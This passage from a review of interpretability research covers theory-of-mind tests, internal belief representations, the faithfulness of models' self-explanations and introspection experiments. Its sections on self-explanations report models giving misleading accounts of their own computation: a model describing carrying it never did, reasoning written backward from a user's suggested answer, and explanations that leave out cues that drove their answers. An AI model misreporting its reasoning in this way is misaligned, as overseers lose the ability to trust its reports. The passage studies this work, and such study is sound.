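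Kosinski then revised the tasks. The final set has 40 tasks, each with eight stories: a false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each. In one control Sam opens the bag, and in another a cousin tells her what is in it, so the controls resemble some of Ullman's alterations. A model solved a task only if it correctly answered all 16 questions about the eight stories. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

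This scoring is strict. A model that answered each question correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶), and one that was 90% accurate would solve only 19%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have answered most of the questions correctly while failing on many of the variations, as Ullman found.

### What the test is meant to show

GPT-4's success doesn't show how it found the answers. The true-belief controls rule out a simple rule such as "the character is always wrong", but a model could have learned a more complicated set of rules about who was present and who read what. Before GPT-4's results appeared, Ullman argued that even a model that passed every variation might not be using theory of mind.

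GPT-3.5's failures don't settle the matter either, because a model can track beliefs and still misunderstand the story. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) examined why models fail on Ullman's stories. According to Keller and Eisenmann's summary, many errors came from gaps in knowledge about the world, such as not inferring that a person who looks at a transparent bag sees its contents. Stating that implication explicitly removed many of the errors.

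Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about whether models have theory of mind to two definitions of the term. Under the first, a model has theory of mind if it attributes the same mental states to people as a human would. The second also requires the model to reach those attributions by the same kind of computation. Most of the positive evidence concerns the first definition, while researchers who alter the stories are usually trying to test the second.

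Their example of the difference is a robot in front of a mirror. Psychologists put a red dot on an animal's forehead, and if the animal touches its own forehead, they take that as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for animals.

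Hu and colleagues prefer the second definition but warn that altered stories can also mislead, because the alterations add task demands, which also affected small models' grammar judgments. People also do worse on Ullman's versions, though not as badly as the models did. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming that it is perfect. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded them on false beliefs but did worse at recognizing faux pas, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion.

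If the second definition is right, researchers have to look inside the models. No one outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the internal evidence comes from smaller open models.

### Decoding what a character believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) studied Mistral-7B with stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. After each story, they added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained one set of linear probes to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether Noor would think it was true.

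They trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, and the best was 78.3% accurate.

The figure of 78.3% is only slightly above 75%, the best score possible from a weighted sum of two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. She accepts the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she missed the swap. As with the color of an Othello disc, no weighted sum of the two facts gives the right answer in more than three of the four combinations. Zhu and colleagues also used 75% as the threshold in their significance tests. The best heads therefore seem to combine the two facts into something closer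 to Noor's belief, though the margin is small. Nonlinear probes did better, but they could have combined the facts themselves.

The researchers then steered the heads with the best probes. One direction represented statements that are true according to the character but false in reality. The table shows the percentage of stories the models answered correctly. The last column is for scenarios the models got right both when the character saw the event and when the character missed it.

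| Model and steering | Character saw it | Character missed it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, belief-against-reality direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, belief-against-reality direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering nearly doubled the number of scenarios in which Mistral got both answers right, so the direction affects something the model uses. In DeepSeek, that number (the last column) hardly changed, and steering seems mainly to have made the model choose the outdated answer more often, whether or not the character had seen the event. Steering Mistral along the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect.

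Mistral's low starting score also reflects a problem with the answer format. In three of the published examples, the model chose the wrong letter before steering but wrote the right belief next to it. In one, it chose the letter for crushed tomatoes and then wrote that the chef believed they were ripe. After steering, it chose the right letter in two of these examples and gave no letter in the third.

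Zhu and colleagues also tried a second set of stories, written as short numbered sentences about people moving objects between containers. The heads that worked best on the first set also tended to work best on the second (a correlation of 0.86), although the directions were only moderately similar. Steering Mistral with the original directions raised its accuracy on the new false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%. The representation therefore doesn't depend entirely on one style of story, but some of what the probes learned probably does. Zhu and colleagues didn't test how the probes respond when the same story is reworded.

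### One slot for belief and reality

Zhu and colleagues' probes show that a model can encode a belief and a conflicting fact at the same time, but they don't show how it keeps the two apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with very short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

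The same few directions in the model's activations control its answers about both believed and real colors. Copying the activations along these directions from a text about a red cup into a text about a blue one changes the answer from blue to red. Directions found using only questions about belief had 89 to 95% as much effect on answers about reality as on answers about belief. The researchers call this set of directions a value slot, because it holds a color without marking it as believed or real.

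They found the separation at the last word of the question, in what they call routers. To test the belief router, they took its part of the activations from a text about someone's belief about another object, in another color, and copied it into the question "The cup is", which models usually answer with the real color. If the router carried a color, the answer would change to the other object's color. If it selected between belief and reality, the answer would change to the color Anna believes the cup to be. The model gave Anna's color in every case.

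A separate router selects reality. Using either router in place of the other produced at most 16% of the effect in the three main models. Deleting the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6% to zero, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. So the model relies on the belief router when it answers ordinary questions.

Steele and colleagues found that a belief router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", though they tested this on only one model.

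A probe would have misidentified where the separation happens. At the color words, a linear probe distinguished colors in the sentence about belief from colors in the one about reality with perfect accuracy, which is unsurprising because the words just before the color differ. But the value slot at those words affected both kinds of answer alike, so the information the probe used there did not select the answer.

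These texts tell the model what Anna believes, so it doesn't need to infer anything. Steele and colleagues also used texts that require an inference: Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about Carol's belief in 99% of cases. Directions that carried stated beliefs also controlled these inferred ones to a large extent, which suggests that both use the same slot. The researchers did not find the part of the network that works out what Carol saw. They cite earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, who described a "lookback" in which the model returns to the action a character observed, once a question makes that action relevant.

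### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A router that selects belief over reality might be specific to minds, or it might select any outdated version of a fact. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three tasks with the same structure, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In these tasks, a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, or an item in a list changes.

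| Task | Outdated version | Updated version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice watches the truck move | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | The photographer takes a picture before the move | The photographer takes it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes | What is `b[1]`? |

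Python code can keep an old value without involving anyone with a mind or a point of view. `b = a.copy()` makes a second list that keeps the old value when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes along with `a`.

The researchers used activation patching on one attention head at a time to separate heads that carry the answer from heads that register divergence. Divergence means that a belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the current state of the world. They paired stories that have the same answer but differ in divergence. In one, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it, so she would go to Elm. In the other, the truck moves from Juniper to Elm and Alice watches, so she would also go to Elm. If a head carries the divergence signal, copying its output from the first story into the second should push the model toward Juniper. This is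 a strong test because Juniper is the wrong answer to both stories.

The heads that responded to divergence were largely separate from those that retrieved the answer. The first group was mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the 48, and the second was mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both divergence and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate tests (a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads). Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern.

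Mostly the same attention heads responded to divergence in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief task had a correlation of 0.87 with their effects in the code task, which involved copied lists, and a lower correlation of 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task.

Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers took 22 heads that registered divergence in the belief stories and computed the direction for divergence separately from each task. They then measured how much each direction shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers to a belief question. The direction from belief stories shifted it by 20.9, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads shifted it by less than 1. A direction computed from Python programs can therefore change the model's answer about where Alice will go.

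The transfer was weaker the other way. On photograph questions, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and on code questions it had 36% of the effect of the code direction. The three tasks share a signal, but each also seems to involve something specific to it.

It is less certain how the divergence signal leads to the answer. When the researchers changed the signal just before the retrieval heads, those heads shifted their attention between the old location and the current one, as expected. But on the false-belief stories, the model still answered correctly 94.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% before the change and 94.7% after a random change of the same size. On the true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% after a random change. The shift in attention therefore explains at most part of how the model reaches its answer.

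Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out belief-specific circuits, which might operate earlier in the text. They patched heads only at the last token of the prompt, by which time the model may already have computed that Alice missed the move. That step requires tracking what people can see from where they are, whereas for a photograph the model only has to track which event came first. A circuit that handled what characters see could feed the general divergence heads, and this experiment would not detect it. The belief stories also followed only three templates, so the model could be using an abstract template of its own.

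### Whether general machinery counts against theory of mind

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) discuss Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology that behavior should be explained by simpler mental abilities where possible. They note that the rule may lack justification, and suggest building a case from several kinds of evidence. Following the rule here would mean attributing these results to an ability to keep old and current versions of a fact apart, since this could explain success on the task without any special understanding of minds.

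This is a good reason not to infer a dedicated system for understanding minds from a right answer about John's cat. It is a weaker argument against theory of mind as such, because any full explanation of how a system tracks beliefs will include parts that also do other jobs. The carrying program from the first section would still be carrying if it kept its carry in the same memory it uses for everything else. If a model stores where Alice last saw the truck and uses that location to predict where she will go, it is tracking her belief, even if it handles a copied list in the same way.

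The comparison with people matters more under Hu and colleagues' second definition, which requires a computation similar to the human one. Brain imaging studies have found that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence that people have machinery specialized for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such preference in the heads they identified. This contrast suggests that the two computations may differ, but some neuroscientists dispute the usual interpretation of the human results.

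Theory of mind includes not only noticing that a belief is out of date, but also predicting actions from beliefs and desires, and inferring beliefs from actions. On the benchmark Zhu and colleagues used, GPT-4 identified false beliefs 98% of the time, predicted the resulting actions 81% of the time, and inferred a false belief from an action only 53% of the time, with two options to choose from. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do much better, but these results show that success on the classic task need not extend to the rest of the ability. Even if a model had the whole ability, the divergence heads alone wouldn't explain it.

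A story with more than two possible answers would be a harder test of the mechanism. Suppose Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Carol last saw it on Oak Street, and it is now on Juniper Lane. A signal that a belief is out of date rules out Juniper Lane for both women, but it doesn't determine which street each would go to. Sahin and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, with three or more locations or with characters who hold different beliefs. To answer correctly, a model would need to connect each outdated location to the right person, and patching could show whether it uses the same heads to do so.

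## Explanations a model gives for its own answers

People also ask models about themselves, most simply by asking how the model got an answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Readers may naturally infer that an explanation is faithful when it is clear and the answer is right.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it gave 95. When they asked how it got that, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, but the researchers found no sign of the carry when they traced the computation.

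To trace the computation, the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the network's activations with 30 million features. Each feature is active on relatively few texts and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing the active features and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths.

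| Step | Path for the size of the sum | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Combine them | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Together the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't need to carry, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer.

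The last-digit path works like the table program from the first section, with a memorized entry for 6 + 9. So the model's explanation is right that it added 6 and 9, but the graph contains no evidence of the carry or of a separate sum of the tens. The researchers also traced the conversation in which they asked for the explanation, and the same features had produced the answer there.

### Changing the last digit

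The same team tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original network. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, the estimate of 92 was mostly unchanged, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

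The wrong answers are harder to interpret. An answer of 98 would make sense if suppressing the 6 made the model add 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more precise test on a different kind of text, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the volume's year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This error is expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8.

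Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation is wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped the addition circuit by rewarding correct predictions, while the model learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, where people usually describe carrying. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares the model with people, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. More charitably, the model may have treated the question as a request to justify the answer, as a teacher might. Even so, its reply would mislead anyone trying to learn how the model adds.

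### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it worked. The replacement model reproduces the network's activations with an error of about 22%, and whatever it misses enters the graph as unexplained input. The graph also treats the network's attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why information moves to a token from one earlier word and not another. The two-path account of 36 + 59 is also a simplification, because the full graph has a third path of intermediate precision.

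Researchers also have to interpret the features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that earlier circuit tracing relied on ad hoc human judgments about what each feature does. According to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, labeling one graph fully can take a researcher one to two hours. They had a language model do the labeling instead. Its labels worked well for questions about state capitals but were too coarse to capture the structure of arithmetic.

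Addition allows an unusually complete check, because researchers can test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before running this check, the team wrongly thought that the feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5".

The interventions show that the model uses the two paths. The evidence that it doesn't carry a digit is weaker, because the graph shows no carry but is incomplete. Still, the two paths can produce 95 without carrying.

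### Working backward from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can also misdescribe the computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. Its graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as an intermediate step. The written calculation appears to derive 4, although the model worked backward from it. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the response moved away from 0.8.

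Prompting alone would have shown that the hint mattered. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at that answer. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The graph also showed the path from the hint to the intermediate step. It didn't show why the model used the hint at all, which probably depends on attention patterns that the method takes as given.

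### Answers with and without a cue

Researchers have used this kind of comparison on a larger scale by asking a model the same questions with and without a cue that points to a particular answer, such as an expert's opinion. If the cue changes the answers, they check whether the model's reasoning or explanation mentions the cue.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) takes this design from a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that a model's written reasoning can systematically leave out a biasing feature of the prompt that drove its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which mentioned the hints they used in only a minority of cases.

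Eftekharizadeh tested small open models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The cue was a statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, and that option was always wrong. After the model answered, Eftekharizadeh asked it in a new prompt why it had chosen its answer. The last column covers only questions on which the model followed the cue.

| Model | Rise in choosing the cued option | Explanations that credit the cue |
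|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 3.1% |

Prompting is enough to establish this result, without access to activations. The two versions of a question differ only in the cue, so a large difference in the answers shows that the cue influenced them, whatever the model writes. The explanations almost never mention the cue, so they leave out an important cause of the answers.

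Showing that a particular explanation is incomplete takes more work. Qwen3-1.7B chose the cued option about 22% of the time without the cue and about 90% of the time with it. So in roughly a quarter of the cases where it agreed with the expert (22 out of 90), it might have given the same answer anyway. In those cases, an explanation that left out the expert could be accurate. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask the same question several times without the cue.

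The format of the test may also have lowered the rates in the last column. The prompt ended with "Because", which encourages a model to argue for the chosen option more than to describe what influenced the choice. The models had only 48 tokens for the explanation, and Eftekharizadeh switched off the Qwen models' longer reasoning. The rates may be higher for larger models or more direct questions.

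### Unused or never named

When a model explains an earlier answer, it processes the whole text again, including the question, the cue and the answer. Eftekharizadeh describes two ways the explanation could leave out the cue. The model might construct a justification from the question and answer alone. Or the cue might influence the explanation without appearing in it, perhaps by leading the model to choose arguments that avoid mentioning it. The omission alone doesn't show which of these happened.

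Prompting can narrow this down a little. A researcher could keep the answer fixed, change which option the expert recommends, and check whether the explanation changes. If it does, the cue has some influence on the explanation. But the model might be reading the cue again, so this wouldn't show whether the explanation draws on the internal state that led to the answer.

Examining activations doesn't automatically settle the matter either. Eftekharizadeh argues that three kinds of internal evidence researchers often cite each need a control that resembles the real test but contains no information about the cue.

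| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for any text | Random sets of similar components |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue, and editing along it changes the explanation | The fitting procedure produces directions that have such effects anyway | A direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels |

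The evidence for use of the cue is then only the excess over the control:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh set three conditions before examining the test data. The real edit must have an effect distinguishable from zero. The control must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the top of its 95% confidence interval. The control's own effect must also be less than a tenth of the effect of changing the cue itself. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the claim that the explanation uses the cue, and failing them means only that the claim is "not established".

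Copying activations from the answering run shifted the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 when that run contained the original cue. Copying them from a control run with a different cue shifted the probabilities by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. Without this control, the first result would have looked like evidence that information about the cue had carried over.

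In Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted direction predicted cue-related differences in the activations with an R² of about 0.95. Erasing that direction had a small but clear effect on the explanation, equal to 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. Random directions chosen to match the geometry of the activations did not account for this effect. A researcher with only that control might have reported that the explanation uses the cue, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The scrambled-label control applies the idea behind Hewitt and Liang's random tags to interventions.

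A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the conditions in one test. But the edits along its cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. The size of the edits could therefore explain the difference.

These results don't show that the explanations ignore the cue. Eftekharizadeh edited only one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to read, and acknowledges that the information could take another route. The sentence about the expert also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still have gotten the cue from there. Jiang's example of a network that stores a value twice raises the same problem. The results do show that a researcher could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a decodable cue and a measurable effect.

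### Omissions and false attributions

A model could also explain too much, by crediting a suggestion that made no difference. In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured both kinds of error. In their main test, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. They then ask the model the same question four times without the suggestion, and sort the cases as follows:

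- The suggestion was influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present, and gave that answer at most once in the four attempts without it.
- It was not influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it.

They leave out the cases in between. Each model also had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none". An omission is failing to name a suggestion that influenced the answer, and a false attribution is naming one that didn't. On balanced accuracy, the measure used earlier for lie detectors, a model scores 0.5 if it always names the suggestion or never names it.

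Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The table shows five of these models, along with a small open model before and after the training described below.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
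| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven commercial models named an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named far more of them, but it also named most of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements were hardly more informative. These models were asked directly what they had relied on, unlike those in Eftekharizadeh's test, so the wording of the question is less likely to explain the omissions.

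The omissions involve a small share of the commercial models' answers, because wrong suggestions influenced at most 5.9% of their answers to trivia questions and 11.8% of their answers about misconceptions. The omission rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is based on 126 cases.

### Training models to credit what they used

Zhou and colleagues also trained open models to do better, using a method called CREDIT. They collected a model's responses and measured whether the supplied information had influenced each one. They then rewrote the final line of each response to match the measurement, left the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the results.

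On a separate test set of 105 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while its false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the other three trained models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers assigned the rewritten lines to the wrong examples, the trained model scored only 0.50, so the improvement came from the measurements and not from practice at writing the line.

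These scores look better than they are, because a very simple rule does almost as well. Crediting the suggestion whenever the model agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, and requires no knowledge of how the model reached its answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore report separate results for answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than chance. On the test set, Qwen3-8B's score for these answers rose from 0.49 to 0.77. This result is lower than 0.86 but more meaningful, since users can already see whether a model agrees with them.

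Training a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning didn't have the same effect. Another version of Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 0.74 when the researchers judged its reasoning but 0.50 when they judged its final statement. Results from hint experiments can therefore depend on which part of the output researchers read. CREDIT has a related weakness. Models often draft the final line while reasoning, and the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of these cases after CREDIT training, compared with 2% before.

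The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. The researchers had trained the models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers. Qwen3-8B also improved on two kinds it had not seen in training, by 0.24 for answers in a tag attached to the question and by 0.11 for users who claimed to be experts. With reworded prompts, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. It hardly improved on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score for crediting search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing.

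Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect, and a better score isn't evidence of privileged access. A model could report influences on its answers correctly by learning that suggestions usually matter on obscure questions and seldom on easy ones, which an outside observer could also learn. The comparison that Song and colleagues used for grammar could test for privileged access by checking whether a trained model judges the influences on its own answers better than those on a near-identical model's answers. An improvement after fine-tuning also doesn't show that the original model had the information and failed to report it.

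The measure of influence also misses suggestions that make a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, even if the model's computation used them. For most users, though, the practical question is whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion. They can find out more reliably by leaving it out and asking again several times in new conversations than by asking the model what it relied on.

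## Reports of internal states: the concept injection experiments

A model can describe itself correctly without using any information about its internal state. It may call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to in training. It may also infer its state from the prompt or from its own earlier text, as any reader could. The first section gave an example of a correct description of this kind, a program that does carry when it adds but prints "I carry the one" only because someone stored the sentence.

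Researchers who want to show that a model introspects therefore need evidence of privileged access as well as accuracy. It is hard to find a fact about the model that researchers can check but outsiders can't work out from the text.

### Reading a thermometer

One early candidate was the sampling temperature, a setting T that controls how randomly software picks tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when T is 1, they have about 0.67 and 0.33 when T is 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 when T is 0.5. High temperatures therefore produce more varied and eccentric text.

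Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their own writing. After composing a short poem about elephants, Gemini reported that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. Comșa and Shanahan dismissed this report as an imitation of human writers. But when they set a low temperature and asked whether it was high or low, Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent responses that it was low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because their "lightweight" definition requires only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state help cause the report. The temperature helped cause this report by affecting the text from which Gemini inferred its answer.

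Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can correctly say whether you have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

Researchers asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low, with the actual temperature set between 0 and 2. All four nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than chance.

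This shows that the models were judging the style of the sentence. But the experiment is a weak test of whether models have access to their activations, because the temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. The only evidence of the temperature available to the network is in the words already chosen.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The condition on computation matters because a researcher with a probe can also read a model's activations, but doing so takes extra computation.

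### Predicting one's own behavior

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing how well different models could predict the same behavior. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and a second model to predict the first model's responses. Every model they tested predicted its own responses better than the other models could. They ran the comparison in both directions for pairs of models, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable than the other.

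Two explanations remain that don't involve inspecting an internal state. Models may be better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. In the grammar experiments described earlier, models predicted their own answers no better than those of a near-identical model. A model could also work out what it would say to the hypothetical prompt and then describe that response. This uses information an outsider lacks, but it tells us what the model would output, not why.

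Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the reasons for their choices. They invented 100 characters who each chose between two items of one kind, such as Macbeth, who chose between condos. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the item with the higher weighted sum. To illustrate with just two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, and condo B has 0.4 and 0.1. A scores 80 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.5 = 47 and B scores 27, so Macbeth chooses A.

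The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They estimated the weights each model had learned from its choices between new items. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
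| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense about condos explains almost none of the accuracy. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. Plunkett and colleagues still don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights without inspecting the process that makes the choices. The weights also belong to Macbeth, so a model might report them as something it has learned about a character.

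Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence that the reports and choices share a cause. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices and saved copies during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had never trained it to report.

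Between these two points, the learned preferences moved about five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model's existing mechanisms for answering questions could use the preferences at these earlier layers. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they also trained later layers.

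They then built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices but differed in whether their reports were accurate. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. This makes it more likely that the accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But these preferences are stored in the weights, so the results don't show that a model can report a temporary state.

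### Adding a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report their internal states by creating a state for them to report. In the method, called concept injection, a researcher adds a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and then asks the model about its "thoughts". The researcher knows which concept was added, but the text of the conversation is the same with or without the injection, so someone who sees only the prompt can only guess whether a concept was injected and which one.

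To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. Injecting the concept means applying ordinary steering with this vector at a chosen strength.

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts and will do so on some trials. They then ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. They start the injection just before this question and continue it through the model's reply.

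Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report.

1. Accuracy. The report describes the state correctly.
2. Grounding. The report depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality. The influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output. This excludes the temperature reports.
4. Metacognitive representation. The model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it, and doesn't just put the state into words.

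The fourth condition explains why the prompt asks whether there is an injected thought. If Lindsey had steered a model toward "love" and asked what it was thinking about, it might have begun "I am thinking about" and then written "love" because the steering had made that the most probable next word. To answer "yes" to the question about injection, the model has to compute something further from the injected state.

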